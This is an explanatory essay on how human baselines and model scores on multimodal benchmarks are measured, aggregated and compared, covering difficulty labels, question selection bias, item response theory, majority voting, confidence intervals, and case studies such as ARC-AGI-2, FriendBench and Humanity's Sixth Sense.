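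The best person got 95.7% right, barely ahead of the best model, Kimi K3, which got 94.5% on the full set. Hartmann then rescored the models on only the comments that person had answered. GPT-5, in a version that could ask for the surrounding discussion, fell from 93.1% to 87.0%, and the best model on these comments, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89.9%. The person's lead over the best model grew from about one point to about six. Six points on 48 comments is about three answers, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. But these comments were evidently harder than the benchmark's average, which the first comparison did not show.

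The same study shows that researchers can reweight a score to reflect how often each kind of question comes up in practice. Hartmann had balanced the three meanings of "they", although the plural is by far the most common in real text. On the balanced set, a group of the more accurate participants averaged 78.5%, 16 points behind Kimi K3. When the meanings are weighted by their natural frequencies, the group's score rises to 92.3% and the best model's to 98.6%, a difference of about six points. The balanced scores are more useful for studying rare uses of the pronoun, and the reweighted scores for labeling large numbers of ordinary comments.

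### Who decides which questions are hard?

Stratifying by difficulty requires labels, which often come from the people who write or annotate the questions and reflect how hard they expect each question to be. The annotators of CrossCheck-Bench assigned each task to one of three levels and checked one another's labels for consistency. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a text-only study of questions about Indian financial rules, annotators labeled 406 questions easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Only three of the twelve models were less accurate at each harder level, as all would have been if the labels had matched difficulty for the models.

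Researchers can also base difficulty labels on models' results. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025) relabeled the questions in MMAU, an audio benchmark whose difficulty labels came from experts, by how many of four models answered each one correctly. This is much cheaper than asking experts, but the labels show only how hard the questions were for those four models and will go out of date as models improve.

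The most direct measure of a question's difficulty for people is the share who answer it correctly. *StateSight* labeled questions "human-easy" if human accuracy was at least 80% and "human-hard" if it was below 70%. The ARC Prize Foundation used human accuracy to balance the splits of ARC-AGI-2. Such labels become circular if the same answers are also used to calculate the human score. Suppose three-quarters of all adults would solve a question. In a group of thirty, the observed share will often be eight points higher or lower, which is enough to make the question "easy" or "hard" by chance. The group will then score higher on the easy questions and lower on the hard ones than a second group would. Researchers can avoid this by using one group's answers to label the questions and another group's to calculate the score.

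The overall score is right on average even if the difficulty labels are meaningless, as long as researchers draw questions at random within each level and weight each level by its true share of the benchmark. Meaningless labels don't reduce sampling error, though. Poor labels also weaken claims about a particular level, such as "people beat models on hard questions", because those claims depend on what "hard" means.

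Difficulty may also differ between people and models. In *FriendBench* (2026), people and models judged how well two people know each other from text, audio or video. The researchers compared how hard each pair was for people and for the most accurate model in each format. The correlation was 0.45 for video, 0.19 for audio and −0.04 for text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A sample with the right mix of difficulty for people can therefore be unusually easy or hard for a model.

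### Questions kept because models failed them

Benchmark builders often discard questions that existing models already answer correctly, because those questions would not help distinguish future models. This selection can create a gap between people and a model that are equally good. For example, people and a model might each answer 80% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes. The builders then keep only the 200 questions the model got wrong. If the model gives the same answers again, it scores 0%, while people still score 80%. A second model that is just as good, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would also score 80%.

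In practice the effect is less extreme. Models share many weaknesses, and a model that answers again may get some of the questions right. But the effect still favors people, and checks by people can add to it. VRIQ kept a puzzle only if two annotators independently agreed on one correct answer. This is a sensible way to remove broken puzzles, but it also removes some sound ones that people find confusing. A benchmark that combines both filters keeps the questions that people solve and models don't. Its human score shows that such questions exist, but gives little indication of how common they are.

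Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share that have a wrong answer in the key. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 candidate questions have this fault and the model gets 80% of the other 980 right. It fails 196 sound questions and probably the 20 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions then rises from 2% to about 9%, and careful people will be marked wrong on them too.

The models that helped select the questions may therefore be at a disadvantage compared with later models, though in other set-ups they may have an advantage. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a text-only test of medical safety in Japanese, checked for this by comparing 15 models from the five families involved in the filtering with three models, including Grok-4, that were not involved. A consistent difference would suggest a bias, although one group might simply contain better models.

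Removing questions for other reasons can also distort a score. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), another text-only study, warns that if researchers discard questions a model may have seen in training, the remaining ones may not represent the original benchmark. If people answered the questions before the removal, researchers should recalculate the human score on the remaining questions. When questions were chosen because models failed them, it would also help to test people and models on a random sample of the original candidates. Comparing the gap between people and models on that sample with the published gap would show how much of the published gap comes from choosing questions this way.

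### Comparing people who saw different questions

When people answer different questions, their raw scores may not be comparable. Anna gets 80% of a set of easy questions right, and Ben gets 50% of a set of hard ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can estimate which of them is better by giving each person an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly is

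P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose Anna's questions all have a difficulty of −1 and Ben's all have a difficulty of 1. Anna's score of 80% then corresponds to an ability of about 0.4, and Ben's score of 50% to an ability of 1. The formula predicts that Ben would get 88% of Anna's questions right, while Anna would get about 35% of Ben's right.

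To put all the questions on one difficulty scale, researchers need some shared questions or random assignment. If one group answered only easy questions and another only hard ones, nobody could tell whether the second group scored lower because its questions were harder or because its members were less able. Hartmann's blocks had shared comments, but the study compares plain accuracies and acknowledges that differences in difficulty may have affected the results.

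*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to compare vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks included arithmetic, vocabulary and mentally rotating shapes. A program chose questions to suit each child's estimated ability, so that younger children would not get frustrated and older ones would not get bored. This made raw scores nearly useless, because children who did well got harder questions. The researchers used more than 309,000 answers to estimate every child's ability and every question's difficulty. From these estimates, they predicted how all the children would have done on all the questions, including those they never saw, and averaged the predictions to get a human accuracy for each task.

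Their version of the model also allowed for guessing. For mental rotation they added a second property of each question, discrimination. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a is the discrimination, b the difficulty and σ the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

A question with a large *a* sharply separates people whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above it. If *a* is close to zero, strong and weak test-takers do equally well, so the question does not measure ability. If *a* is negative, weaker test-takers do better, often because the answer key has a mistake. The same formula works when the test-takers are models.

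It is much less clear that people and models belong on one scale. The method assumes that a question hard for one test-taker is also relatively hard for the others. Tan and colleagues compared the difficulty of each question for children with the models' accuracy on it, and found correlations that were mostly positive but small. Compared with the models, children were better at addition and worse at fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than three-dimensional ones, while for models it was the other way round. An ability estimated from a model's answers to a few fraction questions would therefore poorly predict how well it adds. Models can answer every question anyway, so there is little reason to rely on such a prediction for them.

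The method also needs far more data than most human baselines provide. With two answers per puzzle, as in VRIQ, a puzzle's observed accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to estimate its difficulty. For a baseline of that size, it is better to draw questions at random from each category and rescore the models on those same questions.

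## How do many people's answers become one score, and how certain is it?

Researchers can summarize the same human answers in several ways, and the results can differ by 30 points or more. Suppose five people answer ten yes/no questions about cups on a table. The number of people who get each question right is 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the best of the five gets eight right.

| Score | What it counts | Result |
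|---|---|---|
| Average participant | The mean of the five people's percentages | 66% |
| Pooled responses | Correct answers out of all 50 answers | 66% |
| Majority vote | Questions that at least three people got right | 70% |
| Best participant | The highest individual percentage | 80% |
| Solved by at least two people | Questions with two or more correct answers | 90% |
| Solved by at least one person | Questions with any correct answer | 100% |

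Most readers probably take a human score to mean the average participant's score. Pooling everyone's answers gives the same result only if each person answers the same number of questions. If Anna gets 90 of 100 questions right and Ben gives up after 20 with 10 right, their average is 70%, while the pooled score is 83%. People who struggle are more likely to give up, so pooling tends to give them less weight.

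The best participant's score depends on how many people took part and how many questions each one answered. LeGris and colleagues gave most people only five puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test, and 40.1% of those given training puzzles solved every one they saw. About 300 people in that study would therefore tie for best participant at 100%. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses the middle performer among the people who finished a level as its reference.

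*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify summarizing human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure they use for the model. This rule seems sensible for multimodal benchmarks too.

### What voting does to a score

Suppose three people each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

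0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, although no one in the group is right more than 80% of the time. A vote among five such people would be right 94.2% of the time. BLA's 85% on relative clauses came from a vote among three co-authors, so the average co-author may have agreed with the answer key less often than that.

The gain from voting depends on people making different mistakes. If all three overlook the same half-hidden cups, the vote stays at 80%. On questions that most people get wrong, voting lowers the score. Three people who are each right 40% of the time score only 35.2% by majority vote.

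A vote is a reasonable reference if the alternative to the model is a panel, such as several doctors reading the same scan, but it is too high a standard for comparing the model with one person. A model can also answer a question several times, with its most common answer submitted, and a human vote is easier to interpret beside that answer than beside a single reply.

### FriendBench: the average person, the crowd and the best model

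*FriendBench* reports both kinds of human score. The test consists of 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half the pairs knew each other and half had just met, and the task is to tell which pairs are which. Three separate groups of about 90 online participants each judged the pairs from a transcript, from the sound, or from video with sound. Each person judged about 32 pairs, and each pair received 25 to 35 judgments in each format.

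| Format | Average person | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Video | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

On video, the best model scored about six points above the average person and about five points below the crowd. If a paper reported only one of these human scores, its choice would determine whether the model appeared to beat people.

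Voting raised accuracy on video by 11 points, from 60.9% to 71.9%. If 31 people each had a 60.9% chance of being right on every clip and made their mistakes independently, their vote would be right about 89% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller because people tended to misjudge the same pairs. For one pair of strangers, the researchers estimated that only 22% of people would answer correctly from the video, so asking more people would make the vote more likely to be wrong. On text, people were guessing, so voting could barely improve accuracy.

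The best individuals scored around 75% in every format, including text. Luck could produce nearly the same result without any gifted judges. If 94 people flipped a coin for each of 32 clips, the best would typically get about 72% right. Only one of the 92 people who watched the videos beat the crowd.

Accuracy also hides a difference in how often people and models chose each answer. On video, the crowd correctly identified 74.5% of the pairs who were strangers and 70.2% of the pairs who knew each other. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other, because it answered "stranger" most of the time. If a larger share of the pairs had known each other, the model's score would have been considerably lower and the crowd's only slightly lower.

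### ARC-AGI-2: one study and four percentages

The human study behind ARC-AGI-2 has produced several percentages that are easy to confuse. The ARC Prize Foundation tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-2*). Some came more than once, for a total of 515 sessions. Up to 34 people at a time worked individually at computers in a conference room, mostly at one venue in San Diego. They filled in a survey, completed a short tutorial, then attempted puzzles in random order for 90 minutes. The foundation paid them $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

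The puzzles have the same format as the first ARC-AGI test, and about a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid to complete. When the foundation chose which puzzles to keep, it counted a human solution only if it came within the first two attempts, because models also get two.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 62% | Correct solutions among all 13,405 attempts at a test grid, including attempts at puzzles the foundation later dropped |
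| 66% | Correct solutions among all attempts, reported for the puzzles that passed selection |
| 75% | The success rate after averaging by puzzle, also reported after selection |
| 100% | The share of puzzles that at least two people solved |

The rise from 62% to 66% is expected, because the hardest puzzles were removed. The paper doesn't explain the rise from 66% to 75%, but part of it could come from puzzles that few people tried. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. A puzzle that only two people tried passed selection only if both solved it, so every such puzzle that was kept has a success rate of 100%. If two out of two people solve one puzzle and four out of ten solve another, the pooled score is 6 out of 12, or 50%, while the average of the two puzzles' success rates is 70%.

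Like the 100% for ARC-AGI-3, the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is true by construction. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a web summary of the study, the foundation considered puzzles too hard if fewer than two people solved them, and excluded them. It could therefore have reported 100% however badly people had done, as long as some puzzles remained. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that fewer than two people solved more than 300 of the candidate puzzles. The foundation tested 1,417 candidates, so if both counts cover the same set, fewer than 80% passed.

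A rule that "at least two people" must solve a puzzle also becomes easier to satisfy as more people try. A puzzle that half of all people can solve will pass 25% of the time if two people attempt it, and 99% of the time if ten do. The LessWrong post points out that some very hard puzzles will pass by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two people in a group of nine will solve it.

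The rule is also lenient because a person needed to solve only one of a puzzle's test grids to count as a solver. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes an AI system for these puzzles, reports that machines usually get half the credit for solving one of two test grids. A puzzle can therefore count in full toward the human 100% even if no person solved more than half of it.

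ARC Prize scores models on separate evaluation sets, so none of the four figures is quite right for comparing people with models. The foundation put the easiest puzzles into a public training set, and these puzzles probably raise the 66% and 75% figures. At the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported an average of 60% for people on the semi-private set, which it uses to test commercial models. The LessWrong post's estimate for the same set is 53% or less. It comes from a chart showing that about 4.8 people solved each puzzle on average, divided by the nine or ten who usually tried.

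The people in the study might have scored higher if they had put equal effort into every puzzle, but the pay rewarded them for skipping hard ones, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 study. The researchers counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked at a puzzle for ten seconds and moved on was recorded as failing it.

Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private evaluation set in the 2026 competition. This score is well above every estimate for the average participant and below the 100% on the "human panel" line. Nobody in the study is known to have solved every puzzle in an evaluation set, so the 100% does not show that people still do better than the system.

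Pooling raises scores for machines in the same way. In the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues note that 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one team. The 49% is the pooled score of all the entries, not the score of the best program.

The study also found no statistically significant relationship between performance and any factor in its survey, including occupation, programming skill, mathematical background and experience with puzzles. With 407 people, it would probably have detected a strong relationship, but it could have missed a weak one because each person attempted only about 33 test grids, so individual scores were partly luck.

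The foundation used the results to balance its public, semi-private and private evaluation sets, each with 120 puzzles, so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one point between sets. This makes scores on different sets easier to compare. But with about nine people per puzzle, chance alone could easily change the difference between two sets by two points, so a new group of people might not find the sets as evenly matched.

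### The two people who tested ARC-AGI-1

The human scores for the private puzzles of the first ARC-AGI test are much simpler to interpret. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that two people tried all 100 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Together they solved all 100. Each percentage is one person's score on the whole set, so it is at least calculated the same way as a model's score.

These two people's scores can also be combined in several ways. One person missed three puzzles and the other missed two, and no puzzle was missed by both, so they missed five different puzzles between them. Their average score is 97.5%, and the share of puzzles that both solved is 95%.

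ARC Prize's launch table has a row labeled "at least 2 humans", with 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. According to the LessWrong post, the 98% is the better tester's individual score on the private puzzles, in which case the row compares one person with a panel. A note under the table suggests instead that the figure comes from the public puzzles. Either way, the row doesn't show that ARC-AGI-2 is easier for people, because the foundation had already removed the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that would have kept the score below 100%. The averages in the next row, 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1 and 60% for ARC-AGI-2, weakly suggest that ARC-AGI-2 is harder.

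### How far could the score move?

A different group of people or selection of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval correctly each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

On VRIQ's abstract rotation puzzles, for instance, people gave 56 correct answers out of 60, or 93.3%. For a proportion p from n answers, the Wilson interval, which is also the one *FriendBench* uses, is

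(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.933 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 84% to 97%. The best model scored 84.8% on these puzzles, which is just inside the range. No reasonable interval would close the 40-point gap on three-dimensional visualization.

Even the range from 84% to 97% is too narrow, because the formula treats the 60 answers as independent. But only 20 people gave those answers, and two people answered each puzzle. If a puzzle confuses one person, it will probably confuse the other. In the extreme case, if both people always succeeded or failed together, the study would have only 30 independent results, and the interval would run from about 79% to 98%.

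A better calculation separates the three sources of uncertainty. Some people are better at the task than others, some questions are harder than others, and a person may slip on an easy question or guess a hard one correctly. If everyone answers the same number of questions and every question gets the same number of answers, the variance of the average score is approximately

V = a/P + b/Q + c/N

Here P is the number of people, Q is the number of questions, and N is the number of answers. The variance between people's underlying accuracies is a, the variance between questions is b, and the remaining variation in single answers is c. The interval extends about 1.96√V to each side of the score.

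### More people or more questions?

Suppose people average 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of 5 points across people's accuracies and 20 points across the questions' success rates. Then a is 0.05² = 0.0025 and b is 0.2² = 0.04. A single right-or-wrong answer has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which leaves 0.1175 for c. The table shows what happens if everyone answers every question.

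| People | Questions | Answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | ±9.0 points |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | ±7.7 points |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | ±7.0 points |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | ±6.4 points |
| 5 | 800 | 4,000 | ±4.7 points |

Treating the 200 answers in the first row as independent would give an interval of about ±5.5 points, when the true interval is ±9.0. Recruiting 95 more people narrows the true interval only to ±6.4, because everyone answers the same 40 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, adding people gives a more precise estimate of an average that is too high.

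Researchers can get a much narrower interval without collecting more answers by giving people different questions. Twenty people who each answer 30 questions produce 600 answers. In this example, the interval is ±8.0 points if everyone gets the same 30 questions, but ±4.2 if the researchers spread the answers over 300 questions, with two people answering each.

In *FriendBench*, results varied far more between questions than between participants. On the scale of the statistical model, the standard deviation between pairs was six to seven times as large as that between participants. Adding clips would therefore make the human average much more certain, while adding participants would hardly help.

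People's ability or effort evidently varied a great deal on puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, people solved 76.2% of the training puzzles. If everyone had been equally good, about 26% of participants would have solved all five of their puzzles, and fewer than one in a thousand would have solved none. Instead, 40.1% solved all of theirs and 8.6% solved none, though some of the difference may come from people who left early. With only five participants, one person who gives up can lower the average by many points.

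The question term in the formula, b/Q, matters only if the questions represent a larger set. If people answer every question in a benchmark and the researchers make a claim only about that benchmark, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. A claim about spatial reasoning in general still needs the term, because different questions could have produced a different score.

### Comparing two uncertain scores

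When people and a model answer the same questions, the difference between their scores is often more certain than either score. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. *BudgetBench* (2026), a text-only test of memory methods for AI agents, recommends paired bootstrap intervals for such comparisons. A computer redraws the questions at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. The spread of these differences gives the interval. The computer must also redraw the participants to account for chance in who was tested.

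*FriendBench* used another paired method, McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong. On video, the crowd beat the best model by 5.2 points, a difference of five clips out of 96. Neither this gap nor the model's leads on text and audio were statistically reliable.

*BudgetBench* warns that if an interval for the difference between two scores contains zero, that doesn't show the scores are equal or equivalent, since the interval may simply reflect a small sample. With only nine questions, a single answer changes the score by 11 points. To argue that the crowd and the model perform practically the same, researchers should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps three points either way, and show that the whole interval lies within that range.

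Estimating a score precisely requires more data than most human baselines have. For a score near 80%, an interval of ±3 points requires about 680 independent answers, and ±1 point requires more than 6,000. Estimating the difference between two separate samples with the same precision requires even more.

A narrow interval also does not show how people whom the researchers would never have recruited would score. The person who scored 97% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles has a Wilson interval of about 92% to 99%. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 64.2% with three attempts at each of the public evaluation puzzles, which Chollet and colleagues describe as generally easier. The first person's interval is a fair estimate of how that person would do on more puzzles of the same kind, but a very poor estimate of how the workers would do.

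## What does it show when people score higher than models?

On the invented test about cups on a table, five people average 93% and a model scores 62%. These scores support three modest conclusions. People can find most of the answers in the photographs. The answer key is mostly sound, because careful people would otherwise have disagreed with it more often, unless they happened to make the same mistakes as its author. This model, with this prompt and these settings, did worse than these five people.

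The gap alone doesn't show that the model can't count cups. The photograph it received may have been too small to show the half-hidden ones, or the model may have interpreted "left" as the left of someone sitting at the table. Inferring a missing ability from a low score takes further argument, which psychologists have had a lot of practice making because they often test infants and animals, who can't explain their mistakes.

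### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and fails to understand a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

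Babies have poor control of their hands, so they may drop their favorite toys even if they know that things fall. Psychologists therefore tested this knowledge by showing infants short scenes in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, apparently surprised, so they seem to have already known that things fall.

A better test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

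To infer a missing ability from a low score, researchers therefore have to rule out the test itself as the cause. They change the features of the test that could have caused the failure and see whether the model still fails. Firestone recommends giving machines some human limitations, as Elsayed and colleagues did by imitating the blur of the human eye, and giving people some of the machines' limitations.

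Zhou and Firestone tested people on patterns that look meaningless to them but that image-recognition programs confidently labeled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The programs could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from a few of those labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", they agreed with the programs more often than chance. Part of the apparent difference in vision therefore came from the answers each was allowed to give.

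Sometimes the fairest solution is to give people and models different versions of the task, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. But in changing the task, a researcher can also complete part of it for the model. If a researcher enlarges the corner of an image where a cup is half hidden behind a jug, and the model then counts correctly, it can evidently recognize the cup. But the researcher chose where to look, so the model may still be unable to find the cup on its own.

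### The recognition gap

One reported difference between human and machine vision disappeared when researchers adapted the task to the machine. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people no longer recognized the object. People's success fell abruptly at the end, and the size of this drop is called the "recognition gap". If 90% of people recognize one crop and only 20% recognize a slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

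People's average gap was 0.71, while the machine-vision programs of the time averaged 0.14 on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that the programs lacked critical features and processes that human vision uses for recognition.

However, Ullman and colleagues had used people's answers to find the crops. *Five Points to check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) repeated the search using the answers of BagNet-33, a program that bases its decisions on small patches of an image. The search started with the whole photograph. Each step produced smaller or blurrier versions and kept the one the program recognized best, until the program gave the correct answer a probability below 0.5 on every new version. On the photographs from the 2016 study, the program's average gap was 0.99.

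The sharp drop is therefore not unique to people. Funke and colleagues also point out that in another study, which used machine-selected crops, people had the small gap. The reasoning from 2016 would then imply that people lack features critical for recognition, which is absurd.

The figures of 0.71 and 0.99 are not directly comparable. The human figure comes from the share of people who recognized each crop, which falls less sharply because people differ. The program's figure comes from the probability it outputs, which for one picture of glasses fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. BagNet-33 was also newer than the programs tested in 2016, so the crops were not the only thing that changed. The program and the people needed different crops, so they still seem to rely on different details.

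Benchmarks have a milder form of the same bias if their authors, like VRIQ's, keep only questions that people agree on.

Firestone also describes a difference that remained after his checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when deciding whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone argues that the test can't explain this gap, because the drawings were simple, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and nothing about the task had been tailored to people.

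Yet Funke and colleagues took a larger network that had already learned from ImageNet, trained it on 28,000 images, and got high accuracy on all 23 problems in the original set, including those about sameness. Firestone mentions this result but considers the method inefficient, so the remaining difference is how many examples people and networks need. Funke and colleagues reject even that comparison, because adults come to the test with a lifetime of visual experience. Kim and colleagues had found a real weakness in the networks they trained, but not every network of that general type shares it.

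### Twenty people and a sixth sense

Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS), released in October 2026 by researchers at the companies Scale AI and Elorian, is a benchmark with a large gap between human and model scores. It has 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a silent video clip. Each task asks about something the image or clip implies but doesn't show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Models write free-form answers, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion on the task's checklist.

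*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty people scored 93.1% and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Without the images and videos, the same model scored 6.6%, so the tasks require them. A newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, has since reached 55.4% on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of error of about four points, and it still scores about 38 points below people.

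According to Guo and colleagues, people answered "under the same free-form conditions as the models", meaning that nobody had a list of options to choose from. That description doesn't include what instructions people read, how long they had, or whether they could replay a clip. Guo and colleagues call these people "annotators", the same word they use for the people who wrote the tasks, and don't state whether the two groups overlapped.

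The paper also gives no confidence interval for the human score, but readers can estimate one. People were sure of their answers on 459 tasks and got 94.1% of those right, and they got 85.7% right on the other 63. With one answer per task, that makes 486 correct out of 522. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 91% to 95%, which is somewhat too narrow because only twenty people gave all the answers, and answers from the same person are not independent.

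Overlap between the people tested and the task writers could matter more, but not enough to close the gap between people and models. If a third of the answers came from people who had seen the task before and got everything right, the remaining answers would have been just under 90% correct.

The clearest difference in conditions is in the video tasks. GPT-6 Astra received each clip as a series of still frames, two per second and at most 500 in total. The longest clip lasts 28 minutes, so the model received one frame every 3.4 seconds. Its score on the video tasks rose with the number of frames, from 33.8% with ten per clip to 45.3% with 100 and 51.7% with 500.

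But the images involve no missing frames, and people still scored 94.1% on them while GPT-6 Astra scored 55.6%. That gap of 38.5 points is close to the 40.8-point gap on video, so the handling of video can explain very little of the overall difference.

The selection of tasks probably helped people more. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and only 522 passed three rounds of review. Reviewers removed tasks if they disagreed about the answer, so people would presumably have scored lower on a random sample of all 3,466. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) uses "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Readers could easily overestimate human ability if they took 93.1%, a score on questions that reviewers had to agree about, as a measure of how well people understand everyday scenes.

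Some of the social tasks also have debatable answers. One asks who in a room is paying the least attention to a meeting. The reference answer is a woman who is looking down, but she might be taking notes. GPT-6 Astra chose a man who is looking toward the camera. Guo and colleagues treat the tasks about people's thoughts and feelings as measuring agreement with the annotators, not the truth about the people shown.

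Tasks about physical space are less open to this objection. One asks whether the "T" in a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, apparently because the two line up in the picture, although the stop sign isn't underneath the letter. Across all physical and spatial tasks, people scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%.

### Does the gap survive better conditions?

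A skeptic can always suggest another reason why a model did badly, but researchers can test each one. If the model failed because it had too little time to reason, more reasoning should help, and if it failed because it couldn't enlarge the picture, a zoom tool should help. When a large gap remains after these changes, the test is less likely to be the cause, and a real weakness in the model is more likely.

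HSS passes part of this test. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved its overall score by about 11 points, which still left it far behind people. Guo and colleagues also ran four models on 388 of the tasks inside Claude Code and Codex, agent software from Anthropic and OpenAI that lets a model crop and enlarge images, extract video frames and run code.

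| Model | Software | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% |

Tools closed about a third of the gap between Claude Opus 5's score and the human score, so Guo and colleagues' description of the gap as resistant to tools and extra reasoning is a little too strong for that model. But even the best result with tools was about 34 points below people's score on the full set.

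Tools hardly reduced how often the four models treated things that overlap in a picture as if they were lined up in space, as with the Wal-Mart sign. The models made 102 errors involving this mistake without tools and 101 with them. Most other common kinds of error fell by 19% to 37%. These counts are approximate because Claude Opus 5 sorted the errors using only the written questions and answers, not the pictures.

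Better tools for measuring a flat picture are little help to a model that misjudges depth. In one of these tasks, a light bulb hangs behind a bald man, and the question is where it would land if it fell. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly on all three attempts without tools. With tools, it measured the bulb's position, drew a vertical line down the picture, and answered that the bulb would hit the man's head. It had noted that the bulb might be behind him but dismissed the idea.

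Guo and colleagues didn't report tests with reworded prompts or solved examples. This is a significant omission because a few solved examples were enough to remove the human advantage in Lampinen's reanalysis of the grammar test. I doubt that examples would close a 38-point gap on 522 varied tasks, but that would be easy to test.

Even when every check confirms that people score higher, the result applies only to the models tested. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% on HSS without tools, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 44.6%, also without tools. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from under 1% to almost 100% in about six months, helped by a harness that preserved their reasoning. It is reasonable to conclude from HSS that current models often misjudge depth in photographs, but not that models can't understand space.

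### Which items do models miss?

The size of a gap also depends heavily on which easy questions a benchmark includes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people should find simple, some with images. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% under a stricter rule, which gave credit for a group of four related prompts only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

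So models do very well on one collection of questions meant to be easy for people, and get little more than half of another right. Scores also differ between tests of a single skill. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), a survey of six models, found that they came close to human level at reading text in images. But GPT-6 Astra solved only 58.0% of the text-reading questions in HumanSightBench, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. HumanSightBench excludes questions that models already found easy.

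The individual items a model misses are more informative than the overall gap. The model in the cup test missed 76 of 200 items, and its score would be 62% whichever items those were. If the 76 are a random mixture, the researchers have learned little about why the model fails. If 60 of them show a cup half hidden behind something, the researchers can suspect that the obstruction causes the errors, and test this by photographing the same tables again with the obstructing object moved aside.

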